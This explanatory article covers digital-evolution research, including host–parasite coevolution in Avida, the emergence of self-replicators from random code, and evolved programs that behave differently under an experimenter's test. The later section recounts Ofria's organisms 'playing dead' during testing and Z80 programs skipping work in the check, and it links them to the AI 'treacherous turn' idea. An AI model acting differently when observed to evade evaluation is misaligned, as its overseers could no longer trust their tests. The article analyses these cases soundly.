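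The figure of 17 in 50 is not directly comparable with the 2003 figure of 23 in 50, because the later runs were five times as long and allowed four times as many hosts. The later experiment also rewarded the simpler tasks, all equally, whereas the 2003 control did not reward them.

### Why the hosts moved to harder tasks

A host that performs only NOT escapes a NOT parasite by switching to another task. That alone does not explain the rise in complexity, because the first new task to appear was nearly always NAND, which is as simple as NOT. Hosts could have alternated between the two forever, with parasites following them. Harder tasks give no general protection, since a parasite that performs EQU can infect hosts that perform EQU but not hosts that perform only NOT.

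Zaman and colleagues found the explanation in the number of tasks that hosts and parasites performed. Most hosts performed only one, because one was enough to obtain the resource and each additional task exposed them to more parasites. Parasites often performed four or five, because each additional task let them infect more hosts. They could therefore still infect kinds of host that had become rare, an ability the researchers call a population's "memory".

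Suppose that half the parasites perform NOT, NAND and AND, and the other half perform NOT, NAND and OR. All of them can infect a host that goes back to NOT or NAND. Half can infect a host that performs AND or OR, and none can infect one that performs XOR. Simple tasks evolve more easily, so parasites usually perform them first, and the tasks that remain safe for hosts tend to be complex. The researchers measured the share of parasites that could not infect a host performing each task. During the runs, the safest tasks shifted from simple to complex.

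Rarity is itself an advantage for a host, because parasites gain most from sharing tasks with common hosts. Zaman compared being rare to finding the least-used detour around a traffic jam.

Several further treatments tested this account:

| Treatment | What the hosts faced | Complexity of the hosts' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | coevolving parasites, which the researchers removed halfway | between the runs with and without parasites |
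| Challenge | one parasite at a time, each a mutant picked because it could infect the latest resistant host | the same as without parasites |
| Frozen | the parasites from the middle of an earlier run, in fixed proportions | between the two |
| Replay | the parasites of an earlier run, changing as they had then | between the two |
| Hard start | coevolving parasites, in runs where hosts and parasites began with EQU | apparently the same as when they began with NOT |

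The challenge treatment kept only one host and one parasite at each of its 50 steps, so the population had no rare types and nothing selected for parasites that could still infect earlier hosts. Complexity stayed low, as expected from the explanation. In the hard-start treatment, hosts began with EQU and quickly escaped parasites by switching to simpler tasks. Their average complexity levelled off at about 3 once parasites could infect hosts that performed the easy tasks, which shows that parasites do not favour complexity as such.

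The frozen and replayed parasites did not adapt to the hosts they faced, and the researchers conclude that full complexity requires both hosts and parasites to adapt. The replay treatment is weaker evidence for this than the frozen treatment. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 replay runs, compared with 12 runs under full coevolution and only 3 of 49 in the frozen treatment, so part of the replay's shortfall in complexity may come from a lack of parasites.

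### Genomes that can switch tasks in one step

Evolvability is the capacity of a genome to produce useful variation. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host at the end of every run and tested every program that differed from it by one substituted instruction. They counted the substitutions that replaced one task with another and kept the number of tasks the same. If the swap takes two changes, the host is still open to its parasites when it gains the new task first, and cannot get the resources it needs when it loses the old task first. A single change avoids both problems.

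Such switches were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts also performed harder tasks, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers compared pairs of hosts, one from each treatment, that performed exactly the same tasks. The difference was smaller but still clear.

They attribute it to indirect selection: an individual host isn't favoured for what its mutants could do, but lineages that switch tasks easily are more likely to survive their parasites. Another possibility is that hosts whose ancestors changed tasks many times carry leftover code from those tasks, which one mutation can reactivate. The paired test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, a more recent Avida study, gives some support to the first. Without any parasites, its populations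 in changing environments settled near the boundaries between regions of possible genomes that produce different behaviour.

### Repeating the experiment in another system

In 2026 Kelley, Hillary and colleagues repeated the comparison in Symbulation, a different simulator for hosts and the organisms that live inside them (*Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*). EQU evolved in 16 of 50 runs with parasites. Hosts without parasites never evolved a task more complex than NOT, although they went through about 11,600 generations, compared with 8,600 for hosts with parasites.

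The agreement is good evidence that the result does not come from a quirk of Avida's code. It is not fully independent confirmation, though, because two members of the group, Anya Vostinar and Alexander Lalejini, had earlier written a review with Zaman, *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021). The result also depended on the settings. In trial runs, hosts quickly evolved to skip most of their code, and tasks beyond the first then became rare in every treatment. Kelley's group prevented this by making each host execute at least 100 instructions before it could reproduce.

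In most of these experiments an organism could perform only one kind of task in its lifetime. If that limit applied to the parasite runs, as seems likely, no single parasite could keep several old tasks covered. In that case, different parasites must have covered them collectively, and the effect does not require generalist parasites.

Kelley and colleagues also tried partners that gave their hosts processor time, with the same rule about shared tasks. These hosts also never got beyond NOT. In a second experiment, harder tasks brought larger rewards, and helpful partners could still hold the hosts back, since a host that changed its task lost its partner. When the researchers removed the partners, the hosts quickly began to evolve in new directions. The same matching rule can therefore drive hosts to abandon their tasks if the partner is harmful, or to keep them if it is helpful.

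In *Saved by the Symbiont*, Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues (2026) used Symbulation to study parasites that make their hosts more likely to die during periodic stress. These parasites could also lead hosts to perform harder tasks, but the hosts kept switching between complex tasks that made them resistant to the parasites and simple ones that did not. Zaman's group had expected this cycling if parasites lost the ability to infect earlier hosts, and in this study each parasite could perform only one kind of task.

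### Networks of hosts and parasites

Once there are several kinds of host and parasite, the matching rule produces a network. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two patterns. To illustrate them, suppose four hosts perform NOT, NAND, AND and OR respectively.

| Pattern | Parasite 1 performs | Parasite 2 performs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | NOT | NOT, NAND, AND | parasite 1's host is also one of parasite 2's |
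| Modular | NOT, NAND | AND, OR | each parasite has its own hosts |

Strona and Lafferty (2016), in *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile*, evolved 100 such networks under randomly varied conditions. They also let the parasites' harmfulness mutate, starting with parasites that took all of the host's processor time. They then switched off mutation and let the hosts compete until only one kind was left. The order in which the hosts disappeared showed how vulnerable each had been under the conditions in which it evolved.

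Vulnerable hosts mostly had parasites that could also infect many other hosts. Parasites that depended on one or a few hosts tended to infect the kinds of host that lasted longest. This is because a parasite that specializes on a host about to disappear will disappear with it.

Strona and Lafferty next removed the hosts one kind at a time and counted the parasites that still had a host. When they followed the order in which the hosts had disappeared, the number of parasites fell almost as slowly as possible. It fell considerably faster when they removed hosts in random order to simulate environmental change, and the difference was larger in networks that had spent longer under stable conditions. Records of real fish and their parasitic worms showed a similar difference between removing fish in order of natural vulnerability and in order of the threats they face now.

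The result applies only to short periods, since the parasites could not evolve while their hosts disappeared. Some of the networks were also tiny. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions*, which reuses them, reports that they had between 1 and 65 kinds of host, and the order of removal cannot vary in a network with only one kind.

### Releasing parasites from the past

In a 2023 experiment, Strona's group put old parasites into later communities. They evolved communities for 250,000 updates and took one parasite from each at a random time between updates 50,000 and 150,000. They then reran each history and, at a random point between updates 150,000 and 200,000, put copies of the old parasite into 5 per cent of the cells. By then the parasite's own line had died out. After discarding runs that had lost their parasites before the release, the group had 748 pairs of communities, with the two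 in each pair identical until the release.

Only 3.1 per cent of the old parasites that were released left descendants that lasted at least 50,000 updates, compared with 5.4 per cent of the parasites already present. Released parasites that performed many complex tasks lasted longest, and those released longer after the time they came from tended to die out sooner.

The effect on the hosts was usually negligible. In the 2,500 updates after the release, the number of kinds of host was on average 0.3 per cent lower than in the undisturbed twin. Strona and colleagues reported that 1.1 per cent of releases caused a substantial change, with losses of up to 32 per cent and gains of up to 12 per cent. When the released parasite's descendants lasted, the number of kinds of host fell in about nine cases out of ten, by 4.1 per cent on average.

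Two controls help to interpret these extremes. Undisturbed copies of the same community drifted apart by chance, with differences ranging from a loss of 11.4 per cent to a gain of 6.1 per cent. Releasing a parasite from the same period produced changes from a loss of 13.7 per cent to a gain of 9.3 per cent. Only larger losses can therefore be clearly attributed to the parasite's age. The group could not predict these losses, as its best statistical models explained less than a fifth of the variation.

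Strona and colleagues relate their results to microbes released by melting ice. The experiment shows that rare releases can do disproportionate harm, but its percentages depend on Avida's infection rule and on the number of cells that received the parasite, so they aren't estimates of the risk from real microbes.

### Repeated histories and complete ancestries

Both Strona's paired communities and Zaman's cured hosts relied on repeating a run exactly, which is not possible in laboratory biology. In Avida, a starting number called the seed determines the sequence of random events, so two runs with the same seed have the same mutations and infections until researchers intervene. The cured runs were identical to the runs with parasites up to the moment when the parasites disappeared.

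Avida also records the parent of every program, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the family tree. Zaman and colleagues used these records to find the last common ancestor of all the hosts alive at the end of each run. This ancestor typically lived 3 per cent of the way through runs with parasites and 70 per cent of the way through runs without them. Several families of hosts therefore survived side by side for nearly the whole run when there were parasites, whereas without them one family displaced all the others.

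Ray's hosts in Tierra also stayed more varied alongside a parasite, for reasons that remain unclear. In Avida, hosts stay more varied because infection depends on which tasks the host and parasite perform, so a rare host escapes most parasites.

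## Replicators that arise from random code

Tierra's parasites descended from a program that Ray wrote, and Avida's hosts also descended from a hand-written ancestor. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) recount in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* that Avida's designers wrote this ancestor because they assumed chance would never produce one. The standard ancestor has 15 instructions, each of 26 possible kinds. A thousand processors, each testing a million random programs per second, would take about 50,000 years to find that exact sequence. But many other sequences can also copy themselves. Experiments that start without any ancestor predate both Tierra and Avida.

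### Barricelli's numbers

In the spring of 1953, Barricelli filled a row of up to 512 cells in the Princeton computer with numbers. A cell was either empty or held a positive or negative whole number, which he called a gene. The machine worked out each new generation by a rule, which Ashford and colleagues set out in their re-examination:

1. A number n copies itself n cells away from its position, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative.
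2. If the cell it reaches already held a number m, then n also copies itself m cells away from its original position. This continues until n reaches an empty cell or one it has already reached.
3. If different numbers arrive in the same cell, a further rule, called a norm, decides what happens. The simplest norm leaves the cell empty. Others write a new number there, such as the sum of the two, and so produce mutations.

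A lone number only moves, because the old row disappears. It multiplies only if it lands on another number. The first row below is one of Barricelli's organisms, and the next two rows follow from the rule:

```
cell           4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20 21 22 23
generation 0   .  .  .  .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
generation 1   .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  .  .  .  .  .
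generation 2   5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5  .  . -3
```

The 5 in cell 10 copies itself to cell 15. That cell held a -3, so the 5 also copies itself three cells to the left of cell 10, into cell 7. By generation 2 there are two complete copies of the organism, in cells 4 to 10 and 12 to 18, and part of a third.

Barricelli argued in a 1954 article, translated into English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), that copying and mutation alone could not start an evolutionary process like that of living things. He proposed symbiosis between genes as the missing principle and chose a rule that made symbiosis necessary. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he wrote that his organisms were not living in the usual sense.

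Barricelli also described parasites, groups of numbers that could reproduce only next to a host, which might survive or die. Tierra's parasites also depend on a host, but they do so because they lack copying code. In Barricelli's system the rule copies every number, and a parasite depends on the positions of its host's numbers.

Ashford and colleagues confirmed that sparse random rows soon organize themselves into repeating patterns that spread. They point out that Barricelli lacked the means to check his claims about parasitism and self-repair rigorously. They measured the whole row and did not follow individual organisms, so the evidence for parasites is still Barricelli's own observations.

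His longest runs, of up to 5,000 generations, ended in what he called "organized homogeneity", in which copies of one simple organism filled the row. He reported that he could avoid this by using different norms in different parts of the row, or by exchanging segments between parallel runs.

### Amoeba

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories applied the idea to machine instructions. The first version of his Amoeba had 1,000 memory slots, 700 of which started with random instructions, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted by Tyler (1996) in *Modelling of abiogenesis*. Self-replicators appeared, along with programs that needed outside resources to replicate. Both kinds first lost unnecessary code and later gained routines that made copying faster.

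A later version of Amoeba had 32 instructions, the same number as Tierra. Pargellis had chosen them so that a random sequence would need nine essential instructions to copy itself. But *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes colonies whose members had only seven. They survived because neighbours shared instruction pointers, so each program could rely on code in the next. If each essential instruction has to be one particular kind, a random sequence is 1,024 (32 × 32) times more likely to contain seven of them than nine.

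Members of these colonies, like Tierra's social hyperparasites, cannot copy themselves alone, and no member is clearly the host of the others. Dependence on neighbours can therefore arise before independent copying, whereas Tierra's dependent programs descended from one that could already copy itself.

Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, made it harder for replicators to arise by adding pattern-based memory addressing. Their system had no write protection, so programs could overwrite one another. Replicators still arose, in stages. First some instructions became more common than others, then short building blocks spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks combined into replicators.

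### How common replicators are

Avida allows a more exact answer because researchers can run a program alone and see whether it reproduces. LaBar and colleagues tested three billion random programs and counted as replicators only those whose offspring could also reproduce. Earlier work had found no replicators of five or six instructions, so C G, LaBar and colleagues then tested every possible program of seven and eight instructions in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017).

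| Length | Programs tested | Replicators | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all 8 billion | 0 | – |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 228 million |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 9 million |

If 58 in a billion is typical, about 100 trillion programs of 15 instructions are replicators. The calculation of 50,000 years was correct for one particular program, but it does not measure the chance of finding any of the others.

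Many of the longer replicators do not copy themselves exactly, even with random mutation switched off. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) fixed the length at 15 and found 75 replicators among the same billion programs, but only 22 of the 75 made perfect copies. The other 53 always made the same mistakes, such as leaving a cell or two blank, but their offspring still worked and eventually led to an exact copier. These programs, which the researchers call proto-replicators, widen the range of programs from which evolution can start.

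The 914 replicators of eight instructions form 41 clusters, within which replacing one instruction can turn one replicator into another. The four largest clusters contain nearly three-quarters of the replicators. The replicators use two different copying methods, and no series of single replacements leads from one method to the other without passing through a program that cannot reproduce.

To see which replicator would win, C G and colleagues put ten copies of every replicator into one population and repeated this 200 times. In 131 runs, the most common program at the end descended from one of the same three replicators. All three begin with one instruction that requests memory and two that copy, though the order differs among them, and end with the same five instructions. The second copying instruction probably saves time in the same way as the unrolled loop of Tierra's 72etq.

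The first replicator can also affect what evolves later. In separate runs, only replicators using one of the two methods went on to perform logic tasks. Replicators found at random were generally good starting points. All 58 of the 15-instruction replicators evolved at least one task in at least one of ten runs. The hand-written ancestor did so in only one run of ten, the poorest result. However, about 3 per cent of the random replicators hardly improved their copying speed.

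### Random strings that run one another

In the 2024 experiments of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators arose without anyone having to pick them out. The soup started as random strings of 64 bytes. The best-known version used BFF, a dialect of the very small programming language Brainfuck. A few of the 256 possible byte values are commands, and the processor ignores the rest. The commands move two heads along the string, change the byte under a head, copy a byte from one head to the other, or form loops.

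The system repeats four steps:

1. Choose two strings at random and join them into one of 128 bytes.
2. Run the result as a single program, with a limit on the number of steps in case it never stops.
3. Cut it in half again.
4. Return both halves to the soup, with any changes that the program made to itself.

Suppose string A contains a loop that copies 64 bytes to a position 64 bytes further on. When A comes first in a pair with B, the loop writes A over B, and two copies of A go back into the soup. Each copy can do the same to its next partner. Reproduction destroys the other string, so there is no need for a reaper or a request for memory.

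The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup. A compression program stores a repeated passage only once, so it shrinks thousands of near-identical strings a great deal but random bytes hardly at all. The researchers measured high-order entropy, which compares the variety of single bytes with the compressed size. It rises sharply when the soup still contains many different bytes but repeats them in the same sequences. They also tagged bytes to trace where copies had come from.

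In their summary, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe increasingly complex dynamics after a takeover but do not mention parasites or resistance. The rules of BFF make parasites like Tierra's unlikely. Tierra's 0045aaa gained by being shorter than its host, but every string in BFF is 64 bytes long, so a string that loses its copying loop has no less to copy. Such a string is also likely to be overwritten by the first replicator it meets. Other forms of exploitation may still be possible, such as a string that redirects its partner's heads.

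Replicators also arise from random programs in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), where they solve tasks as well.

### Appearing and taking over

Compression can only detect replicators that have already spread, so it misses those that disappear soon after they appear. Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari from the 2024 team, therefore built a test for individual programs.

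The test puts a program in the first half of a joined string, fills the second half with random bytes and runs it. Whatever is then in the second half moves to the first half of a new string, again next to random bytes. After five runs, the first half should hold the fourth generation and the second half the fifth. The test goes through this whole chain nine times with different random bytes and then counts:

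- the positions where the first half matches the original program in at least three of the nine chains;
- the positions where the second halves match one another in at least three chains.

The score is the lower of the two counts, from 0 to 64, and a program that scores 48 or more is considered a replicator. The threshold is below 64 because bytes that do nothing may be left over from the partner. The number of runs is odd because some replicators invert themselves each time they copy, so only every second generation matches the original.

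The cut-off of 48 is somewhat arbitrary, but any value above about 20 gives similar results. This is plausible because three of nine random bytes agree at a given position only about once in 800 cases, so unrelated strings score close to zero. The test still misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position, and it wrongly accepts one design that shifts by two places with each copy and eventually destroys its own four-byte copying loop.

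With this test, Knierim and colleagues could compare the paired system with random sampling, in which programs never meet:

| Where the programs come from | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| the paired system | 5 million |
| random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| random bytes, in the proportions that the paired system writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
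| random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| the same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because heads that start 64 places apart are at the same position in each half, which makes an exact copy easiest. The researchers describe the last method as roughly 25 times as efficient as the paired system, which fits the 2.5 million pairings needed on average. Each pairing produces two programs to test, so the factor per program is about 53.

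Before a takeover, each pairing changes only between one in 100 and one in 50 of the strings' bytes. Knierim's group therefore also tried random mutation at similar rates, without pairing the programs. When each byte had a one-in-100 chance of changing, one program in 990,000 was a replicator with the best mixture of bytes, compared with one in 440 million when all byte values were equally likely.

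These results show that pairing strings is not an especially effective way to find replicators, but they don't show that it is useless. Starting from the same uniformly random bytes, the paired system needed about a sixth as many programs to find one as sampling did, and about one-ninetieth as many as gradual mutation. The methods that beat it used a better mixture of bytes, and the two best mixtures came from people who knew which bytes were commands and how the heads worked. The proportions taken from the paired system are also 17 times better than uniform ones. Pairing may therefore work partly by enriching the soup with useful bytes, much as the mixture of instructions shifted in Amoeba before any replicator appeared. However, the paired system's proportions come from just before a takeover, so replicators that were already spreading may have influenced them.

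Natural selection begins only when replicators can spread, which requires pairing. A replicator that is never paired with another string has nowhere to write a copy, so it remains a single program until a mutation breaks it.

The same distinction explains the results of an experiment on how replicators are assembled. Knierim and colleagues define a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Each merger has a depth because it can build on earlier ones, and it had been claimed that limiting this depth stopped replicators from emerging. The group cancelled every pairing that exceeded a limit and restored both strings. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as two, but they did not take over the soup. Even when copying was forbidden, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting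 one, 40 per cent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million rounds. The limits had prevented replicators from spreading, which a compression-based measure could not distinguish from a failure to appear.

### How much of the copying the system does

The counts from different systems are not measurements of one quantity, because the systems leave different amounts of work to the program:

| System | What the system provides | What the program must do |
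|---|---|---|
| Barricelli's numbers | all copying | have its numbers in the right arrangement |
| Tierra | a block of memory on request, and a start for the copy | find its own ends, set up the registers and run a copying loop |
| Avida | the same, plus one instruction that copies and moves both heads on | place the heads and repeat the copying instruction |
| BFF | a partner string to write into, and the cut that separates the two | place the heads and run a loop |

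This is why eight instructions are enough in Avida, whereas the shortest self-replicator that Ray found in Tierra had 22.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* makes the more general point that in such systems the interpreter or simulated machine does most of the construction, and the program mainly copies a description of itself. John von Neumann's self-reproducing design of the 1940s was a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell changes according to its own state and that of its neighbours. The pattern itself had to contain the machinery that read the description and built the copy, and later estimates put its size at 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Christopher Langton's 86-cell loops also contain their own copying mechanism.

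A program that prints its own source code, known as a quine, is not a replicator in this stricter sense, because it reproduces its text but not whatever runs it. Similarly, digital organisms multiply only inside the simulated machine that gives them memory and a processor.

The ability to carry out any computation does not guarantee replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* constructs a cellular automaton in which moving heads read and write cells. A single head can carry out any computation, but it stops when it meets another head or enters cells that another has marked. The heads therefore cannot pass information to each other, and the paper proves that no active pattern in this world can multiply without limit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found a less extreme case, a minimal language in which self-replicators can exist but none had arisen from random code in their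 experiments.

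## Programs that adapt to the experimenter's test

When an experimenter tests programs to decide which to reward or remove, the test becomes part of the environment in which they evolve. Selection may then favour programs that run differently during the test than they do the rest of the time. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, encountered this around 2000. An experiment published in July 2026 produced something similar, starting from random code.

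### Ofria's filter

Avida programs benefit from performing tasks and from having code that still works after copying errors. Ofria wanted to study this robustness without interference from the tasks, so he tried to stop copying speeds from rising. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment.

Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, as he had expected, but then began to rise.

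He eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the population received random ones. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they read the test's numbers. The system kept them because they seemed not to reproduce at all, but in the population they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria then drew the test's inputs at random, in the same way as the population's. This helped, but speeds kept rising because the programs now performed their time-earning tasks only sometimes. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, it gained speed in the population.

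The experimenter finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This probably worked because there was no separate setting in which a program's code could run differently.

### Why selection is enough

Ofria told Discover (2005) that the programs "said, 'Let's play dead'". A program can behave this way without representing a test or foreseeing deletion. Neither account prints the evolved code, so the following is a reconstruction.

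Avida's language has instructions that compare two numbers, such as a program's inputs, and skip the next instruction depending on the result. A mutation can make the copying loop depend on such a comparison. The test always used the same numbers, so the comparison always came out the same way there. In some mutants, it would have stopped the copying on those numbers and on hardly any others. Such a mutant passes the test because it is slower there than its parent, but it loses almost no speed in the population.

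If the system took the parent's speed from the same test, then once a program had scored zero, any mutant offspring that also scored zero would pass, however fast it was in the population. An offspring that had lost the trait would copy itself in the test and so score higher than its parent, and the system would delete it. The filter would then preserve the trait and no longer limit speed. The trait would bring no advantage until a mutation that raised speed occurred in the same line, which would explain why speeds were flat at first.

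Performing a task only some of the time can be an advantage, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a task doubles a program's speed and a variant performs it half of the time, so the variant runs 1.5 times as fast on average. The system tests only mutants, so the variant's exact copies are safe. If half of its offspring carry a harmless mutation, the filter deletes half of those, or a quarter of all offspring. The variant still produces surviving offspring 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13, times as fast as a program that never performs the task. If every offspring carried a mutation, this rate would fall to 0.75 and the trait would die out.

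### A recollection without data

The story comes from Ofria's memory, not from a controlled study. In the version published in Discover, the programs stopped processing numbers during the test, while in the 2018 version they stopped copying themselves. Either behaviour would pass the test, because the filter deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents. The Discover version also omits the random inputs and the final solution. Neither version gives the number of runs, the copying speeds or the evolved code.

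According to *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021), the events were part of the research behind *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Wilke, Ofria and others. The paper's abstract describes 40 pairs of populations that evolved under identical conditions except for the mutation rate. When programs from such pairs competed, a higher mutation rate always shifted the advantage to the one that copied itself more slowly but withstood errors better. This is the kind of robustness Ofria had tried to isolate, but the abstract doesn't mention the filter or give data on programs that pass a test by failing to copy themselves.

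Lehman and colleagues published 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers, selected from 90 submissions. Most had never been in print. Because the editors looked for surprises, the collection cannot be used to estimate how often evolving programs get around a test. But in both of Ofria's accounts, given 13 years apart, the programs responded to the test's fixed numbers, and selection could easily produce that result.

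Muehlhauser presents the case as an early example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well under observation until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. The outward pattern is similar, but Bostrom's system reasons that good behaviour will get it released. No such reasoning was needed in Avida, because the filter deleted the variants that were fast in the test and left the others.

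### Copying and arithmetic in 32 bytes

The 2026 experiment provides many runs, a varied penalty and the evolved code, all of which Ofria's story lacks. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, by Francesco Cicala and colleagues, most of them at Google, adds a test to the kind of soup in which random strings run in pairs and rewrite each other.

The soup contains 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s. They live in 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 cells with its own polynomial to evaluate, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so anything beyond the simplest polynomials needs a loop that adds repeatedly. In every round, or epoch, the system does the following:

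1. It gives each program a one-in-64 chance of having one byte replaced at random.
2. It pairs programs, 95 per cent of the time with a neighbour in the same niche and otherwise with a program from anywhere in the soup.
3. It runs the first program of each pair alone, with an input between 0 and 15 in a register called D, and reads the answer from register E. It repeats this check with three different inputs.
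4. If all three answers are right, the pair is very likely to interact. If not, the chance is 30 per cent.
5. It runs interacting pairs joined together, as in BFF, for up to 512 instructions.

Solving the task does not copy a program. It only gives the program's own copying code more chances to run.

Two kinds of replicator dominated the soup, one after the other. The first, which the researchers call Load–Push, consists in its simplest form of two byte values, repeated sixteen times:

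```
01   load the next two bytes into a register
C5      (data)
01      (data)
C5   push: write the two bytes into the partner's half
```

The data bytes have the same values as the instructions, so every push extends the pattern. The pushes start at the far end of the partner's half and work backwards. The program has no loop, and all of it is used for copying.

The second kind uses LDIR, an instruction that copies a byte, advances the read and write addresses by one, and repeats. The program needs only four bytes. Two set the write address to 32, where the partner begins, and two encode LDIR. The other registers already hold suitable values at the start. The Z80's designers built into this one instruction a copy loop that took ten instructions in Tierra's ancestor.

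The number of solved tasks fell as Load–Push replicators spread, because these replicators had no room for arithmetic and overwrote programs that did. LDIR replicators then took over, and the number grew only after they appeared.

LDIR replicators also withstand mutation better. Cicala and colleagues replaced a random byte in a replicator and let it copy itself, for one, four or eight rounds. LDIR programs made perfect copies most often. A random change has only a one in eight chance of hitting one of their four essential bytes, and LDIR copies the other 28 whatever they contain. In a Load–Push program, every byte is part of the copying code.

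This robustness was enough for LDIR to win even in 100 runs without the check, though more slowly than in 100 runs with it. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks, since an LDIR program has room to solve them. But removing the check also changed how often programs interacted. Every pair interacted in the runs without it, while in the other runs programs that failed the check interacted only 30 per cent of the time and so went through about three times as many mutations per interaction. Those extra mutations alone would favour the more robust replicator, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the tasks.

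In further runs, the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions but deliberately left a fourth, LDD, available. LDD copies one byte at a time, so a replicator has to supply its own loop, and the researchers' test version took eleven bytes. LDD replicators still replaced Load–Push consistently when there were tasks, although much more slowly. Without tasks, the replacement was incomplete after ten million epochs, ten times the usual length of a run.

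The arithmetic tasks were harder for programs that also had to carry copying code. When the system copied programs itself, runs solved the quadratic tasks more than 96 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 to 60 per cent when copying had to evolve. For cubic tasks, the rates were 21 to 31 per cent when the system did the copying and 4 to 7 per cent when copying had to evolve. Without exchange between niches, runs solved nothing beyond linear tasks. Putting the whole population on a single task did not help, even with partial credit for near misses. As with EQU in Avida, programs reached the harder tasks by way of simpler ones.

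### Code that runs differently during the check

Cicala and colleagues also charged programs for the time they took in the check. A program that passes interacts with this probability:

```
chance  =  1 − C × k / 512
```

Here k is the average number of instructions a program executes per input, and C is the size of the penalty, normally 0.3. The researchers tried eight values of C from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs each. When C is 0.7, a program that uses all 512 instructions has no better chance than one that gives wrong answers.

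Programs executed fewer instructions in the check when the penalty was higher (a correlation of −0.61 across the 800 runs). They did this mostly by executing HALT, which stops the program, as soon as the answer was ready. The penalty did not affect how readily solutions emerged.

In a minority of runs, programs ran differently in the check than in interactions. They could do this because register D always starts at zero in an interaction, while in the check it holds the input, which is zero only one time in sixteen. Some programs had a conditional jump that led to HALT only when D was not zero.

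Others skipped the copying. During the check, the partner's half is blank memory that the system afterwards discards, so copying into it costs 32 to 46 instructions and achieves nothing. One program that computes n² avoids this cost by using the same bytes in two ways. Z80 instructions vary in length, so what a byte means depends on where the processor starts reading:

```
bytes 3 to 6     ED 4B ED B0
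read from 3      a single instruction that loads a number from memory
read from 4      4B      sets the number of bytes to copy to 32
                 ED B0   LDIR: copies the program into the other half
```

The processor first reads from byte 3 and copies nothing. The program then adds the value in D to a register so that the result is zero only if D is zero. If D is zero, the program jumps back to byte 4 and copies itself. Otherwise it calculates n² by adding n repeatedly.

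The program responds to an input of 0 and does not detect the test itself, so it also copies itself during a test that happens to use 0.

With the normal penalty, the formula gives these chances of interacting:

| Program | Instructions in the check | Chance of interacting |
|---|---|---|
| gives the right answer but never halts | 512 | 70% |
| computes 2n and copies itself every time | 55 | 96.8% |
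| computes n² and copies itself only if D is zero | about 26 | 98.5% |

Halting can therefore be worth more than 25 percentage points, whereas skipping the copy is worth only two or three. This may be why HALT became common and conditional behaviour stayed rare. Conditional halting became more frequent as the penalty rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21). The researchers describe conditional copying only in some lineages and do not say how common it was.

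### Evading a test and saving time in it

Ofria's programs and these ones both depend on a signal that the experimenters did not intend. The same code ran in two settings and could read a number that differed between them.

Ofria's filter was meant to stop copying speeds from rising, and the programs that failed to copy themselves in the test made it useless. The check in the Z80 soup tests whether a program can evaluate its polynomial and counts the instructions it uses to do so. Both results are still correct when a program skips the copy, because the program gives the right answers and uses fewer instructions. The count would be misleading only if someone took it as the number of instructions the program uses during interactions, when the copying does run.

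Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. To prevent endless computation, its users limited how much processor time a candidate program could use. Some candidates stayed within the limit by evolving to sleep forever, which used no processor time but did not repair the software.

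## Whether the evolved strategies have a purpose

In the caption to his flow chart of Tierra's parasites, Ray writes that the parasite calls its host's copy procedure "with the expectation that control will return to the parasite". The phrase attributes a state of mind to a program of 45 machine instructions, but it helps explain why a hyperparasite, which keeps control, defeats the parasite.

### What "expectation" adds to the mechanism

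The parasite's CALL stores a return address. An ordinary host's RET uses that address, but a hyperparasite's jump does not use it. This describes every step without saying that the parasite expects anything.

A person can notice when an expectation fails and react, but nothing in the parasite compares the stored address with where the pointer has gone. Its processor keeps executing the hyperparasite's code, and it doesn't set the error flag because those instructions succeed.

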